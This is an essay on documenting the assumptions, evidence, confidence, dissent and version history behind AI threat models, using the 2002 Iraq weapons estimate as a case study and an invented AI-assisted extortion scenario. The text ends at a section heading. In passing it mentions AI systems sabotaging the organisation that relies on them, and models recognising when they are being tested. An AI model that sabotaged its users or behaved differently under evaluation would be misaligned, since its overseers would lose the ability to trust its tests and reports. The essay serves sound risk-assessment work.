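# Recording assumptions, evidence and uncertainty in AI threat models

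## What a threat model is and what the record around it contains

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, the steps involved, and what the system adds at each step. The idea comes from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts try to anticipate who might attack and how. Companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers) now write threat models to decide which dangers to test for before a release and how strong the safeguards have to be. Outside researchers and specialists in fields such as biology and computer security also contribute.

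Most of these threat models concern extreme harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys practice at the Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives the usual criteria: the AI model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines offer, the damage must be large, there must be a credible path to it, and it may come too fast to stop or undo. The actor can also be an AI system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules on catastrophic risk, describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", and one of its cases is an AI system that sabotages the organisation relying on it.

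In an invented case, a small criminal group wants to extort money from mid-sized companies. It has to choose a company, obtain an employee's login, move from that account to the systems that hold valuable files, copy the files, and demand payment for not publishing them. The members write passable emails and know how to collect a ransom, but none of them can do the middle step, which requires moving through a company's network without setting off alarms. A threat model for this case lists the five steps and notes what an AI model would contribute to each. It would improve the emails slightly and might supply all the skill needed for the middle step. This contribution is called uplift, meaning how much more likely or able someone is to complete a harmful step with the AI system than without it.

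### From the threat model to a release decision

If the middle step is what stops the group, the developer needs to test whether its model can do that step.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes common ways to assess whether a model helps attackers, some of which take more work than others. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the assessment can stop there. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has the specific ability that, according to domain experts, attackers need and lack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the scenario from start to finish, with and without the model, and the difference in their success rates is a direct estimate of uplift.

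The bottleneck test depends most on an accurate threat model. An AI model's failure at the middle step is evidence of safety only if that step really is the obstacle. If criminals can hire a network specialist cheaply, the developer has tested the wrong thing and the reassuring result is misleading. A simulation depends less on identifying the obstacle correctly, but it takes far more time and expert labour.

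Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their rules call for stronger safeguards. For the extortion case, the threshold might be an AI model that lets people with no experience of intrusion take over a defended company network. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum describes the logic as "if-then", in which a developer adds safeguards if a model has the ability, then judges whether they are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

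In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its rules. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on internal tests of the model and expert assessments.

A developer's response when a model reaches a threshold is a policy choice, and it can change while the threat model stays the same. OpenAI had once said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A decision can also cover more than one model. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is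 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves. For example, how much extra extortion a capable model would cause depends on how many groups try, which companies they choose and how well those companies defend themselves. Capability tests don't measure these factors, so the people writing the threat model have to estimate them, mostly by judgment.

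### The documents in which threat models appear

Readers mostly meet threat models inside three kinds of document, and the amount of reasoning on show differs a good deal between them.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and by June 2025 more than a dozen companies had one. GovAI, an outside research group on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first framework paired each capability level with required safeguards, and that the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks later became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

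Threat models in a framework tend to be short, and some are unfinished. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, includes "Research Categories", which are areas that could lead to severe harm but for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and ways of testing. A second, more public document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, mentions structured processes for developing risk scenarios and threat models. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) explained that it shows how the company's practices line up with new legal requirements, while the *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Neither document alone covers all of OpenAI's threat models.

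A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. It is the place to look for evidence about a particular model. Because each card covers one release, it is poorly suited to recording an argument that spans several models or years.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer sets out threat models, evidence, safeguards and the overall level of risk across its models. Anthropic introduced the requirement in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, and promised a report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, effective that July, each report has to cover how the company chose its threat models, what they are, the test results and safeguards for each AI model, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI bases its approval of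 new models on two documents, a capabilities report and a safeguards report.

Most of the people who write a threat model work for the developer. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, then receive it. Outside the company, the readers are regulators, safety researchers, journalists and rival developers. Authors easily forget one other reader, the employee who inherits the threat model two years later, when the people who wrote it have left.

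### Five parts of the record

That later employee also needs the record around the threat model. The record has five parts, each containing information that nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards.

| Part | What a later reader could not answer without it | In the extortion case |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | What did the authors take as true, and is it still true? | The group has no access to a network specialist. |
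| Evidence | What did they actually observe for each step, on which model and under what conditions? | Results of the middle-step test, with the model version and the tools the testers gave it. |
| Confidence | How good was the basis for the judgment: a solid body of evidence or an informed guess? | The authors think success at the middle step unlikely, but testers made few attempts. |
| Dissent | Who disagreed at the time, and for what reasons? | A security analyst argued that specialists are cheap to hire. |
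| Version history | Which text was in force when the developer decided, and why did it change later? | A dated note that the authors rewrote the middle step after a new model came out, with the reason. |

Parts of this already exist in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims, four of which state a likelihood in the title, such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". One claim is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this as a claim is good practice because readers can then challenge whether the list of threats is complete, as well as the items on it. A separate section on limitations acknowledges that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the authors believe, which would weaken much of the evidence. The report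 opens with the changes to company policy since the previous report.

Assumptions are harder to find in most documents because authors rarely notice the ones they all share. Jackson and colleagues propose a system for tracking assumptions. Version history is the easiest part to keep. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public page of dated notes on its policy. The entry for 29 April 2026 records that version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of risk reports.

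Dissent is the easiest part of the record to lose, because a document that executives approve tends to present a single view. Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism goes to the chief executive, the board and the Trust along with the risk report. The company also asks any external reviewers to publish their disagreements and the reasons for them.

### Why the reasoning has to carry the weight

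Engineers in most fields can manage with somewhat worse records because they can check their models against outcomes. An insurer, for example, can discover that its flood model is wrong by comparing it with flood records. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with AI risk modelling, where the catastrophes being modelled have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. A risk model cannot be shown to be valid without checking it against outcomes, and waiting for those outcomes would defeat its purpose.

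Nuclear engineers face a version of the same problem, since meltdowns are rare. But they can break a meltdown down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and they have historical failure rates for many of these. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert judgment rather than historical data. AI risk also differs from mechanical failure in that a criminal group may study the safety report and look for a way around it.

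Jackson and colleagues found serious problems with the data even in cybersecurity, where attacks happen every day. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and the public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers make AI part of their routine work, it also becomes harder to tell how an attack would have gone without it, which is the baseline for measuring uplift.

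Developers and analysts can partly test a threat model. A developer can run a controlled trial of a single step, such as giving novices an AI model and a hacking challenge, and compare the result with the one it expected from the threat model. Analysts can also vary one input at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. If the extortion estimate barely changes when the number of active groups doubles, an error in that number matters less. These checks are useful, but they cover only single steps or internal consistency, and a consistent threat model can still be wrong about criminals. They also depend on the record, because analysts can't vary an input that nobody wrote down.

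The absence of a catastrophe after a release also settles little. The safeguards may have worked, the threat may never have been real, or the attackers may not have tried yet. The main thing left to check is the argument itself, and outsiders do check it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR, a research organisation that studies the dangers of frontier models, questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. Readers can assess the methodology and the conclusion separately only when the reasoning is published.

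### Public and internal versions

Anthropic shows different readers different amounts of the reasoning in its risk reports. Under its current policy, it shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance, and a redacted version with the public. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, it gives them everything except what it must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

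The grounds for redaction are legal duties, trade secrets, personal privacy and public safety. Public safety is the ground specific to this kind of document. A public version of the extortion model could safely include the five steps, the step where the AI model helps most and the overall finding. The internal version would also include the prompts that got the AI model to complete the middle step and the kinds of misuse the company's monitoring misses, which together would substantially help an extortionist.

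Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiering of this general sort, sharing the higher-level insights from a risk model widely and keeping detailed scenarios, numerical inputs and structural components for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that structure may often be more useful than the raw numbers, which can be more sensitive. An outsider who knows the field can use even a bare list of steps to spot a missing one or to object that specialists are cheap to hire, but cannot judge from it whether a test was hard enough or an estimate reasonable.

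Anthropic's policy calls a report "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The policy requires external review if such a report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. For all other reports, the company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

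## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons: unstated assumptions and lost dissent

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, and that month the CIA published a shorter public version. Nearly all the main conclusions in both were wrong. The case is useful to people who write threat models because investigators later compared the secret assessment with what the agencies knew and with the public version.

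Two inquiries did most of this work. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed over 30,000 pages of documents for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission, which the president had charged with explaining how the agencies could have been so mistaken, produced its *Case Study* (2005).

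The secret document was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative written judgment that US intelligence agencies produce together on a security question. An agency that disagrees with part of an estimate can formally record its dissent in a footnote or an alternative view under its own name, as agencies did in 2002.

### An estimate in under three weeks

The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their last comprehensive joint assessment was from December 2000. On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war, Senator Richard Durbin asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for an estimate and an unclassified summary for the public. Three more senators had sent similar letters by 17 September.

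Four officers of the National Intelligence Council, which manages estimates, divided the work. To save time, they began with text from existing agency papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September, spent the 25th meeting with the agencies' analysts and sent out a second draft on the 26th. Senior representatives of the agencies approved the estimate on 1 October. The council's vice chairman told the Senate committee's staff that an estimate typically takes three to six months. The council also skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman thought they would have been "an amen chorus" because, in the vice chairman's view, nobody disagreed.

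Analysts interviewed for the Senate chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* described how the rush had harmed the estimate. A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that the text said, without a caveat, that Iraq was "vigorously" seeking uranium from Africa. Many readers read only the key judgments, the summary at the front. An analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) said that this summary did not properly reflect the body of the document because the agencies had failed to coordinate it. But most of the analysts believed they would have kept their main conclusions even with more time, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws.

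The White House released the key judgments in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The estimate forecast that Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade, and between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own fissile material. The agencies also judged that all key parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active, and that most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They concluded that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of agent. They thought a new drone was probably intended to deliver biological agents.

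After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for these weapons. It found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile production facilities, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The agencies had been right only in saying that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond the United Nations limit.

### The belief that nobody listed

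These judgments depended on a belief much older than the estimate, that Iraq had kept some of its weapons and would make more once UN inspectors left, as they did in 1998. Analysts had good reasons to suspect this. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden its programmes and lied to inspectors. The agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. By 2002 analysts worried about underestimating Iraq again.

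The WMD Commission considered the belief a reasonable hypothesis. It criticized analysts because the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" and they then demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons and read contrary evidence as a sign of deception.

The dispute over aluminium tubes is the clearest example. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while the Iraqis said they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but the CIA thought the rocket explanation was probably a cover story. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspected plant, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. Analysts and intelligence collectors assumed that sources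 who denied that Iraq had weapons were lying or ignorant.

The agencies used similar reasoning in the key judgments. They wrote that they were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception", and they had high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of the programmes. But analysts would have detected just as little if the programmes had not existed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, analysts had too little information to tell whether Iraq was hiding its activity or had stopped it.

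Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons programmes predated the Gulf War. If the drafters had listed "Iraq kept weapons after 1991" as an assumption, they would have had to write down the basis for it, and readers could have seen how old that basis was. The drafters could also have named in advance an observation that would count against the assumption, such as inspectors visiting the suspected sites and finding nothing.

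The unlisted belief also affected which evidence the agencies gathered. In its guidance to the people who ran human sources, the intelligence community asked them to find out where Iraq kept its weapons and how much it was producing, but not whether the weapons existed. The developer in the extortion case would make the same mistake if it tested the middle step without asking how easily such groups can hire a specialist.

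The agencies already had formal methods for challenging a shared belief, including "red teams" and devil's advocates. The Senate committee found that nobody had used them on Iraq's weapons because nobody had seen a need. The CIA also taught new analysts to look for assumptions in their own and others' work, but the committee had the impression that this was the first lesson they neglected. In February 2004 the head of the CIA's analysis directorate told her staff that the danger of inherited assumptions might be the most important part of their craft to examine.

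### From a tanker truck to 500 tonnes

The committee traced the judgments on chemical weapons back through a series of earlier ones. Analysts first treated the presence of a specific tanker truck as a possible indicator of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Largely from that judgment, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and had as much as 500 tonnes of agent, much of it added over the preceding year. Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that such trucks can decontaminate an area where people handle chemical weapons, but can also be there in case of fire.

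The committee called this "layering", meaning building an assessment mainly on previous judgments without substantial new reporting. It considered layering legitimate and often useful, provided that analysts carry the uncertainty of each judgment forward to the next. In this case, the analysts began with "possible" and "may have" and ended by stating that Iraq "has begun renewed production".

Suppose, for illustration, that a conclusion depends on three inferences in a row, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but someone who sees only the last inference, with its 70 per cent, will think the truck is much better evidence than it is.

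The biological judgment was layered too. The agencies' main reason for claiming that the programme had grown was their belief that Iraq had mobile production facilities, and most of the reporting on those came from a single human source, code-named Curveball. American intelligence never had direct access to him. Defense Department officers translated and passed on reports from his debriefers but did not vet him. The WMD Commission later established that he had made up his story.

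The key judgments state that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW [biological warfare] agents" and then estimate how much the facilities could produce within three to six months. They do not mention that the claim came largely from one man, or that American officers had no direct access to him. Someone who read only the key judgments could not have known how thin the evidence was.

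The CIA's operations directorate knew of problems with Curveball's reliability but did not tell most of the biological weapons analysts elsewhere. More serious doubts emerged after the estimate came out and before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, although he was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech.

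Information from a second source appeared in both the estimate and the speech even though the agencies already knew he was a fabricator. The WMD Commission blamed this partly on the lack of a uniform rule for recalling or reissuing reports from a discredited source. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which had first circulated his report, also failed to warn the people relying on it.

### Three dissents in two documents

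The unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), became known as the white paper. The classified key judgments include three dissents, which are worded very differently in the white paper.

| Who dissented, and on what | Classified key judgments | White paper's key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| INR, on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | A two-paragraph alternative view with reasons, and a pointer to it in the opening paragraph | "Most analysts" think that Iraq is rebuilding it |
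| Energy Department, on the aluminium tubes | A sentence in brackets directly after the majority view, naming the department | "Some believe" that the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| The Air Force's intelligence director, on the drone | A separate point naming the office, with the reason that the drone's small size suggests reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think that it is probably for biological agents |

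INR, known as the lone dissenter, did believe that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up the relevant abilities. But it considered the evidence inadequate to conclude that Iraq had a comprehensive weapons programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was ordering very large quantities and taking unusually little trouble to keep the purchases secret.

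INR also called the reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The uranium claim is on page 24 of the estimate, but INR's remark is on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. According to Kerr, the CIA later left the remark out of its analysis of the weapons declaration that Iraq submitted to the UN in December 2002.

The Energy Department, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It did not accept the tubes as evidence of this, although the majority found them compelling. It relied on other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspected sites and the reports of uranium from Africa. A reader of the full classified estimate could compare the two dissents and see that INR had challenged some of that evidence.

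The white paper described "most intelligence specialists" as disagreeing with "some" about the tubes, so its readers could tell which side was larger but not what the people on each side were experts in. The army's experts on conventional weapons supported the CIA. They thought the tubes poorly suited to rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its own view. Public readers would have needed to know that nuclear and rocket experts were contradicting each other about which use the tubes suited.

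Tenet told the Senate committee that he had not known about the dissent on the tubes until the agencies drafted the estimate in September 2002, although they had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001. CIA analysts wrote the president's daily intelligence briefing, and the CIA officers who presented it could choose whether to mention other agencies' views.

The Air Force had primary responsibility for technical analysis of the drones. The Los Angeles Times, in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, reported the Senate committee's complaint that readers of the white paper could not learn that the Air Force disagreed. The phrase "most analysts" may also have been false, since Kerr writes that, according to the committee, most analysts believed the drones were for conventional missions. At least one INR analyst disagreed with the majority judgment on the drones but did not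 join the Air Force's footnote, and blamed the speed of the process. The footnotes in the estimate therefore understate the disagreement.

### One judgment in both versions

The sentence on chemical stockpiles changed more than most. In the classified text, it begins "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical warfare] stockpile". The agencies estimated that Saddam probably had at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the previous year. In the white paper's key judgments, this became "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents."

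The word "probably" appears in both versions, so the stated likelihood did not change. The public version omits the admission that the agencies had little information, the lower figure of 100 tonnes, and the claim that much of the stock was new. The full range does appear several pages later, again without the admission. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes between the two documents all pointed towards greater danger. Most of them did, but removing the claim about new stock made the sentence slightly less alarming. Another exception is the removal from the key judgments of the assessment that there was an even chance that Iraq's programme included smallpox.

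The white paper also made a gap in the evidence look like a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The classified key judgments include the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The white paper instead attributes the lack of information to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts" and describes specific information as "yet to be uncovered".

The drafters also removed "we judge" and "we assess" throughout, which turned opinions into statements of fact. Officials told the committee that they had done this "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. Someone added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to a sentence about how Iraq could deliver biological agents. Neither Tenet nor Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, could say who had added them.

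Part of the confusion came from how officials put the white paper together. They had started it in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, months before the senators asked for an estimate, and then merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after a year of investigation, committee staff were still trying to find out how the key differences had come about. A dated list of edits with reasons would have answered the question quickly.

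Some of the cuts had a proper justification. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet wrote that the judgments on when Saddam might use his weapons were left out because the CIA had to protect its sources and did not want to show Saddam what American intelligence could and could not see. The same reasons could have justified dropping the admission about the stockpile, but it is harder to see how they justify leaving out the names of the agencies that dissented.

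The white paper counts as significantly redacted under the test that Anthropic now applies to its public risk reports. Most people could not compare the two sets of key judgments until July 2003, after the invasion. The rest of the estimate stayed secret for longer. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, requested the document, the CIA sent back 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text.

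### The defence of the estimate

Officials who had worked on the estimate replied that they had stated their confidence in the main judgments and set out the alternative views in detail. John McLaughlin, the acting director of central intelligence, conceded in July 2004 that the key judgments were not adequately qualified. But he argued, as Kerr reports, that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate".

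This is a fair point for people with access to the classified text. INR's alternative view was in the key judgments and hard to miss. An Energy Department analyst told the Senate committee that the estimate had "turned out fair", because the department had got its position on the tubes into the text.

The confidence levels are weaker support for the defence. The agencies stated high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and it did not. They also put several different claims under one label, with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs". The evidence on missiles was good, while the nuclear claim was the subject of a formal dissent. Yet the list of confidence levels refers to INR's view only under a separate entry on when Iraq might have a bomb. (US intelligence agencies later adopted formal standards for expressing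 likelihood and confidence.)

Readers also could not have learned of the biggest error from the alternative views, because no agency dissented in the key judgments from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Recording disagreement cannot expose an error that everyone shares. The only protection is to write the shared belief down as an assumption and look for evidence against it.

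Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion, because hidden weapons were still the most plausible explanation for Iraq's behaviour. The WMD Commission took a similar view, writing that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy the stockpiles, and the Commission thought doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them.

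Jervis's argument seems right for chemical and biological weapons, but more doubtful for the nuclear programme. As late as December 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild it. They changed their minds because of the tubes, but INR examined the same tubes at the time and was not persuaded. If more agencies had accepted the Energy Department's analysis of the tubes, they might have kept the cautious wording of 2000. This is not certain, because the Energy Department itself rejected the tubes as evidence and still sided with the majority on the programme as a whole.

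### What better records could have changed

Some improvements would have taken almost no effort. A CIA analyst later said that it would have been more accurate to put "we assess" in front of "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Members of Congress would then have known that they were reading an inference. If the agencies had noted beside the claim about mobile facilities that most of the reporting came from one source, Powell's staff would have known what to question. The agencies could also have found and withdrawn the claims that came from a known fabricator if they had kept a list of the judgments that depended on each source.

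A written assumption would have been most useful between November 2002 and March 2003, when inspectors were back in Iraq and the agencies could compare their claims with what the inspectors found. About two weeks before the war, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If analysts had written in advance that such a finding would be a reason for doubt, they would at least have had to explain why they were dismissing it. They might still have dismissed it, because they could attribute it to Iraqi deception.

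Better records could not have made up for missing intelligence. The US had no human source reporting on these programmes from inside Iraq after 1998, and more careful drafting could only have made that gap clearer.

It is also uncertain how much of the overstatement was an honest mistake. Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, argues that the sudden shift from earlier assessments suggests, but does not prove, undue influence by policymakers. It cites the vice president's repeated visits to CIA headquarters, the speed of the work and the unusual number of dissents. If policymakers did exert such pressure, better notes would not have removed it, though a history of each draft might have exposed it.

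The effect on the decision to go to war is even harder to judge. Before the agencies finished the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney had said publicly that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate.

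## Logging the assumptions a threat model rests on

An assumption log lists the statements that a threat model takes as true. For each one, the authors record what they base it on, how confident they are, what would show it to be false, and which owner is responsible for keeping it up to date. The agencies that wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq never listed their belief that the country had kept its weapons, so nobody had to defend it.

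Threat modelers build a log by first finding their assumptions, including the ones they never wrote down. They word each one so that it could turn out to be false and fill in the other details. Then they work out which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### The extortion case in numbers

The extortion case can illustrate this with invented numbers. In this example, the group makes 200 attempts a year, and an attempt succeeds only if the group completes every step in the table. The table treats copying the files and getting paid as a single step.

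| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | What the AI model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a company with valuable files and the money to pay | 0.30 | 0.45 | Better research on companies |
| 2. Obtain an employee's login | 0.40 | 0.60 | Slightly better emails, which add up because the group writes to many employees |
| 3. Get from that account to the valuable files | 0.50 | 0.60 | Some of the skill the group lacks |
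| 4. Copy the files and get paid | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |

Each figure is the chance of completing a step once the group has completed the earlier ones, so the figures can be multiplied. Without AI, the group can expect 200 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 6 successful extortions a year. With AI, it can expect 200 × 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 16.2. The developer adds stronger safeguards because this is slightly above its threshold of 15.

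Nobody in the group has the skill for the third step. Its chance of success without AI is still 0.50 because at half of the companies the stolen login already opens the valuable files. At the other half, someone has to move through the network unnoticed. The authors expect the AI model to manage this one time in five, which raises the chance of completing the step from 0.50 to 0.60.

### Finding the assumptions

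Intelligence analysts use a technique called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) defines it as a systematic effort to make explicit and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning. In the short version that IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* takes from Beebe and Pherson (2015), a group that includes outsiders brainstorms assumptions, writes them on a whiteboard and criticises them. The group then sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and refines the list.

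The online guide *Key Assumptions Check* applies the technique to the hunt for a sniper who was killing people around Washington in 2002. The profile described a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The guide splits this profile into five statements and assesses each one. For example, a credible eyewitness reported the white van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The guide assesses the statements with hindsight, but splitting up the profile would have been useful at the time too, because police could have doubted the van without discarding the rest.

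RAND, an American research organisation, developed the second method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army's long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans, whether or not people regard it as a fact. One of its examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which looks like a fact but depends on indirect measurement.

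*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes a narrower definition of "assumption" from US joint military doctrine, which separates facts, or information known to be true, from assumptions, which are suppositions. RAND's broader definition seems better for threat models, because authors tend to stop checking a statement once they have labelled it a fact.

To find assumptions that nobody wrote down, Dewar and colleagues recommend asking what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to make sense. An army that decides to stress attack over defence, for example, must be assuming something about its future enemies. A promise to produce excellent soldiers is less informative, because no army would choose to produce bad ones.

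The same question applies to the extortion model. The developer chose to test whether its AI model can move through a network, which makes most sense if the group cannot simply hire a specialist. Both calculations also use 200 attempts, which is right only if having the AI model does not lead the group to try more often. That is doubtful, because the AI model makes each attempt easier.

Dewar and colleagues tried their method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed their writers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. In the sample they published, they considered only the implicit assumptions arguably important. This is one case, judged by the method's inventors, but it suggests that someone should question a threat model's authors as well as read the model.

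Some assumptions stay unwritten because they are awkward. The doctrine took for granted that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which Dewar and colleagues call a suppressed assumption. They advise planners to review such assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary. At an AI developer, an awkward assumption might be that executives would delay a profitable release if a test went badly.

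### Writing the entries

An assumption is useful in the log only if an observation could contradict it. "Where a stolen login is not enough, the AI model gets the group to the files one time in five" meets this standard because a test could show that the real rate is lower, whereas "AI could help criminals" is too vague to test.

The warning sign is the hardest field to fill in. Dewar and colleagues use the term "signpost" for an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. They say the main difficulty is finding signs that are unambiguous and not planted to mislead. This matters for extortion because criminals hide what they do. A lack of reports about hired specialists would be a poor sign that groups don't hire them. Advertised prices on criminal forums would be a better sign, although some adverts will be scams.

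The log also needs an end date, because almost any assumption will fail eventually. Dewar and colleagues therefore ask only whether a plausible event could overturn an assumption within the period the plan covers. The four entries below, also invented, cover the next 12 months.

| Assumption | Basis | Confidence | Owner | Warning sign | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The group makes 200 attempts a year, with or without the AI model | Police reports on similar groups | Low | Head of threat intelligence | New police data suggest 185 attempts or fewer, or a sharp rise after release | Yes |
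| A2. Where a stolen login is not enough, the AI model gets the group to the files one time in five | A small internal test | Low | Head of cyber testing | A larger test puts the rate below one in nine | Yes |
| A3. The group cannot hire a network specialist | One outside adviser's opinion, which a security analyst disputes | Low | Head of threat intelligence | Specialists advertise at prices the group could afford | Only if A2 fails |
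| A4. The AI model does not help the group copy files or get paid | The group already knows how to collect a ransom | Medium | Cybercrime analyst | Victims report that AI-written demands made them more willing to pay | No |

### Testing which assumptions are load-bearing

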